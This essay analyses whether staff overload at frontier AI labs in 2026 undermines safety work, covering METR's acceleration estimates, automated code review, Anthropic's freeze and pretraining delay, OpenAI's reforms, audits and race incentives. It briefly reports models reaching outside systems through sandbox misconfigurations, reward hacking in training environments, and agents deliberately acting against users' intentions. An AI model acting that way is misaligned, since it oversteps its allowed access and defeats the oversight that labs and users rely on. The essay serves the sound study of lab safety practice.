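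Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's central estimate on Anthropic's benchmark index was a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

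If models improve twice as fast, a six-month gap between Anthropic's Risk Reports covers as much progress as a year did before. The gap covers about eight months' worth of progress at 1.3 times the old rate, and 18 months' worth at three times. Staff who keep to the same timetable therefore have more new behaviour to understand for each report.

Their existing tests also become less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, it can't show how much better the next model is, and someone has to write a harder test.

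The pace may already have affected a safety judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This could mean that the assessment lagged behind the models. It could equally be an honest disagreement about an ambiguous threshold, which more staff time wouldn't resolve.

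METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic must also have given its faster researchers more computing power for experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. AI's share affects which policies would slow progress, but not how much change evaluators have to assess.

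*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is slightly surprising because Anthropic had named human review as a bottleneck in its own work. Perhaps software has taken over enough of the checking, or people have begun to approve changes faster. Code review may also matter less to model training than to the rest of the company. Anthropic redacted METR's details on bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

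### Whether automated review makes up the difference

Software can check every code change at any hour, without fatigue. Anthropic now uses a Claude model to check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. In the company's test on past changes, the model would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Existing checks had missed all of these bugs, so the model added to the company's review capacity.

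Heavier workloads could easily cancel this gain. If software catches a third of the faults that people miss, but busier people miss 50% more than before, the same number get through. The test also used bugs from past incidents, which Anthropic describes as mistakes its engineers had missed. A Claude reviewer might do worse on code that Claude wrote, because Claude could make and overlook the same kinds of mistakes. Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raised, which would determine how much human time it saves.

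AI can also do maintenance that staff keep putting off. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Repenning and Sterman's capability trap depends on maintenance competing with daily work for the same people's time, so automated maintenance that needs little staff time could help organizations escape it.

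The main argument against relying on automated review is that it can find bugs without people learning what they would have learned from reading the code. A reviewer who reads a change from another team finds out what that team is doing, and may remember it months later when something odd happens.

There are some signs of thin understanding among Anthropic's staff. One employee said that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". Another said that asking colleagues for small favours had created "a little mutual awareness", which is lost when people ask Claude instead. These are two comments from internal discussions, not a survey, but they are first-hand, and Anthropic had little to gain by publishing them.

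Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool. People usually decided what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Someone who works this way can know what a program is for without knowing how it handles an unusual case. People with more expertise in the subject succeeded more often, which suggests that human understanding remains useful even when Claude writes the code.

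Research is mixed on whether AI-written code is harder to work with. He et al. cite one study in which AI assistance weakened developers' understanding and sense of ownership. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble maintaining code that others had written with AI than code written without it. Neither study tested whether people recognise a safety hazard that spans several teams' work.

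People may also trust the software too much. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked drafts, 30% of which contained errors. When told the true rate, all 40 looked something up. When told it was 3%, 29 of 40 looked up nothing, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases, compared with none when reviewers knew the true rate. Every reviewer who looked up a line that exposed the error corrected it, so the failures came from too little checking rather than a lack of ability. The reviewers may have been AI models following a prompt, so the experiment is more useful for showing how misplaced trust can cause errors than for predicting how often people would make them.

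The same paper proposes that a lab that can accept a fault rate of *q* should skip review only after auditing about 3/*q* items and finding no faults. If the true rate were *q*, the chance of *n* clean audits in a row would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3/*q*. A lab willing to accept one fault in 1,000 changes would need 3,000 clean audits. The rule assumes that the auditors recognise every fault, and a lab would have to repeat the audits as its models and code changed.

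Automated review probably adds capacity for catching ordinary bugs and violations of any safety rule that someone can state precisely enough for software to check. It is a weaker substitute for people when the hazard is new. Its overall effect therefore depends on what reviewers do with the time it saves. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers approved more changes without comment and didn't examine more of them in depth.

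### Figures that would settle more

Frontier labs don't seem to regularly publish the numbers that would measure overload most directly:

- **Open flags per reviewer.** With the rate at which flags arrive and the time each one takes, this would show whether a backlog is growing. Anthropic has said that it fell behind on RL environments, but not by how much.
- **Alert response times.** OpenAI has given one example, the delay on 19 July. A year of such times, split by weekday and weekend, would show whether on-call staff are slower when several alerts arrive together.
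- **Evaluation hours.** The most useful figures would be the number of staff testing each model and the share of their time that went on following up odd results.

Outsiders also lack a good measure of how labs divide their resources. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

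Publishing these figures could distort them. A reviewer whose manager wants fewer open flags can dismiss more of them, so the figures would need to come with audits of dismissed flags. Labs also have a legitimate reason to keep some details private, since an attacker could exploit knowing when on-call staff are slowest to respond. Labs could still give the full records to outside assessors and publish quarterly averages.

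## What labs changed when they paused work or moved staff

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some of their work, and Anthropic also moved many staff onto safety and security. Comparing safety lapses before and after these changes gives only a rough test of whether overload contributes to them, because neither company kept a comparison group and both changed their tools and rules at the same time.

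### Anthropic's freeze of April 2026

When faulty RL environments began to appear faster than staff could check them, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. The quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the shared software, while environment owners tested and repaired their existing environments. Rewards and environments now have to follow an agreed specification. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, and a repaired environment needed a new certification before it could enter another training run.

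The queueing model helps explain why a freeze can work so quickly. Suppose the reviewer who can judge 20 flags a day has 200 waiting. If 19 more arrive each day, she needs about 200 working days to clear the backlog, but if none arrive, she needs ten. Once arrivals return to 19 a day, she is as close to overload as before. Any lasting benefit has to come from changes the company made during the freeze, such as a specification that prevents some faults. A freeze is also a way out of the capability trap because it gives staff time for maintenance.

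Anthropic flagged faults in over 10% of its production environments, ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. This is probably the best public evidence that a lab can find more hazards when it gives staff time to look. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had said how many of these environments its old software had already flagged. If most were already flagged and waiting for review, the main problem was a shortage of reviewers' time. More reviewers would have made little difference if the old software had passed most of them as sound, because the main problem would then have been detection. Anthropic could find out by running the old software on the environments it flagged.

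### The engineers moved to security

In early April, Anthropic's security team began a separate effort after concluding that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, and that security had to grow with the infrastructure instead of working "at a fixed capacity". About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

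Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. This is better than a fixed end date, which would let a team leave just because the month was over. But outsiders can't judge how strict the criteria were without seeing them, and engineers who are keen to get back to their own product have a reason to think they have met the criteria.

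The 150 engineers reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, blocked outbound traffic from computing clusters by default and retired old shared services. These are familiar security measures, so technical difficulty probably doesn't explain why Anthropic hadn't taken them sooner. Lack of time and a choice of priorities are both more likely explanations, the latter because Anthropic already employed these engineers and had them building products.

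The effort left out evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had reached outside systems during a partner's tests in January, so a search of evaluation transcripts in April could have uncovered the problem. Extra staff didn't help because nobody had asked them to check evaluations.

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of pre-release models, briefly paused its own, and ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. The monitors found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, so such faults were quite easy to find once someone looked. None had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

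Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for human review at the end of August. Reviewers' time was evidently still scarce, but the shortage was much less dangerous because models were not training on the environments that were awaiting review.

### OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face break-in

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI does not seem to have published a figure comparable to Anthropic's 10% of environments, so its pause is weaker evidence of what staff can find with more time.

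In the August technical report, OpenAI set out plans for tighter network and access controls across its research systems, regular automated security testing, more monitoring of chains of thought, and a central process for responding to incidents. By November it was monitoring its models across most internal and external uses, including all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Outside testers had found training runs that OpenAI was not monitoring, and it now monitors them.

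Centralised incident response targets the right problem, since different teams had held the warnings from May, June and July. It can also shorten delays. Suppose two responders each receive 16 alerts in an eight-hour day and can judge 20. If they keep separate queues, an alert takes an average of two hours to resolve. If they share one queue, the average falls to about 67 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog.

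The gain disappears if the responders don't understand each other's alerts. A central team will know less about a given training run than the researchers who built it, and it can't connect warnings that those researchers never report. If OpenAI monitors three times as many sessions at the same false-alarm rate, its responders will also have three times as many false alarms to rule out. Whether the reforms reduce overload therefore depends on how many people OpenAI has added and how well it filters the alerts.

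In the autumn OpenAI also shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin reported. In 2025 its leaders had launched a version of GPT-4o despite testers' doubts, so this is some evidence that OpenAI's priorities had changed. But the two decisions are difficult to compare, because a failed test is harder to dismiss than a vague impression. Shelving the launch is weak evidence about workload. It may even have added to the testers' work, since they had to assess another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release in November.

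### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wrote that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei would extend it if the company had not made enough progress by January.

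Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in recent months. Constantin (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, and adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number suggests a lot of maintenance was overdue, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many a company of this size would normally find.

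Some readers suspected that the pause would set Anthropic back less than it seemed. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a pretraining run and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a pause that was only for show. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

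The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Even so, much of the progress continues during the six weeks without pretraining, because research goes on in other parts of the system.

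This estimate measures when dangerous models will arrive, not how much attention staff can give each hazard before then. If the safety work before a training run takes ten weeks and staff have five, they will have to skip half of it or rush. With six more weeks they can finish, even if rivals and continuing research mean that dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. The transfers could add still more staff time. A hundred people working on safety for six weeks would contribute 600 person-weeks, or nearly 12 years of one person's time, and more if they stayed after January.

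A long delay could also leave staff as overloaded as before. If researchers spent the six weeks building environments for the January run, reviewers would have more to check when it began. An outsider would need to know how much safety work was outstanding in November and in January to tell whether the delay restored capacity.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as an experiment. It is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build a better one. Lifland expects that keeping to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock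 (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimate is not an independent check. The effect is limited because researchers would keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse.

The wait might help testing more than it helps the timetable. In the earlier calculation, a hazard that takes testers two months on average to find had an 11% chance of being found within a week. That chance would be about 21% in 14 days and between 63% and 77% in the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation. The benefit depends on people testing the model during the wait and on someone acting on what they find.

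### Would more staff and slower releases be enough?

Amodei makes the main case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling them. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, is more guarded. He told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were "a good first step", but that companies had to use the time to build preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing.

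New staff take up their colleagues' time before they save any. Suppose a safety team has 20 experienced people working 40 hours a week, and 20 newcomers join. At first, each newcomer takes ten hours a week of an experienced colleague's time and does ten hours of useful work. The team still gets 800 hours of work done, but the people most likely to recognise a hazard have a quarter less time to look for one. Later, when each newcomer does 30 useful hours and needs only two hours of help, the total rises to 1,360 hours. If newcomers take three months to reach that level, staff who moved at the end of November would add little before January.

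The people Anthropic is moving know more than ordinary newcomers, though. Someone from the RL team knows how the environments work and may remember which ones caused trouble, and safety teams often lack that knowledge. The original team then loses it unless the two groups keep talking. A long transfer makes more sense than a short one, because the new team spends time training people early and benefits later.

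A second objection is that present methods may not be enough, even with more time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says Amodei believes that "operational excellence" and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments seek an international agreement. If they are right, a lab could end staff overload and still be unable to build the next models safely.

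### Running a lab like a nuclear plant

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team, wants labs to learn from nuclear power plants. Constantin reports that Robinson means several layers of backup and unhurried planning, so that one person's error can't cause a catastrophe.

In Anthropic's July incidents, one wrongly configured environment was enough to put models on the internet, which supports Robinson's point about backups. If two barriers each fail one time in ten, and do so independently, both will fail together only one time in a hundred. But the second barrier adds nothing if both rely on the same false assumption, such as that the test has no internet access, and that assumption defeats them both. OpenAI's technical report similarly concludes that security controls should be independent of one another.

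Robinson's proposal is harder to apply to decisions about a model's behaviour. Nuclear engineers know a lot about how a reactor can fail, and they can use the same design for decades. A lab may write a careful procedure for one model and then find that the next behaves differently. Each new check also takes staff time, so a lab that adds procedures without adding people could make overload worse. Staff might then complete the checks with little thought, and leaders could mistake the paperwork for safety. During Columbia's last flight, for example, NASA's managers cared a great deal about whether engineers had requested images through the proper channel.

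Lifland also doubts that rules based on risk assessments are the right way to slow the field now, because the science behind those assessments is immature. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power companies use for AI research. A cap would probably be easier to verify than a judgement that a model is safe, but a reviewer could not use it to identify which environments were faulty.

### Letting outsiders investigate

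METR wants companies to log serious incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search training data and interview staff. For the most thorough investigations, they would also retrain models without certain data to see whether the bad behaviour disappeared. The interviews matter most for understanding overload, because an agent's transcripts don't record how many other alerts a responder had open.

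Amodei supports a more permanent arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside each company with access much like an employee's. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators are more likely than visiting auditors to notice a growing backlog, and they can ask about it before an incident occurs.

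However, audits may be too slow to keep up with new releases. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and Anthropic released new models in September, October and November 2026. By the time investigators explained one model's behaviour, many customers might be using its successor. METR suggests publishing narrower initial findings sooner, which would help. Investigators would also take up the time of the engineers who know most about the incident, who are usually the ones repairing the fault. There are few qualified auditors, so more audits could shift the backlog from labs to auditors.

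Access alone doesn't give auditors the power to stop a lab's work, so Amodei wants government to be able to block commercial release and internal training or use of frontier models if the risk is unacceptable.

### Changing the incentives to race

All of these remedies cost a lab time that its rivals may not spend. Axios describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The numbers below are an invented example of how much a lab values each outcome:

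| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Lab races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the other lab does, a lab gets one point more by racing than by slowing down, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Suppose a law imposes a 2-point penalty on any lab caught racing, and inspectors catch racing with probability *p*. Racing is then worth 4 − 2*p* if the other lab slows down and 1 − 2*p* if it races too. Slowing down is better in both cases only if *p* is more than one half. A weak inspection system would therefore leave the incentive to race in place, however strongly the labs endorsed the law. This is one reason Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the first step towards coordination.

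Amodei also believes that companies can improve each other's incentives without a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay, according to ABC News. A one-day rise in a newly listed stock can have many causes, but investors did not immediately punish the company.

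Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic tries to lead on safety while racing to superintelligence, and so encourages its rivals to race too. Anthropic had earlier proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI, but the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. Actions such as the November delay are better evidence of sincerity than essays, but we can't tell from a six-week delay by one company what it would do if a rival pulled ahead.

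Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need government support to be lawful, and that agreements with authoritarian governments would be hard to verify. Even if an agreement held, it would only give labs the opportunity to review their work properly. A lab could keep its promise to train fewer large models but move the freed staff to smaller experiments, leaving its reviewers with as much to check as before.
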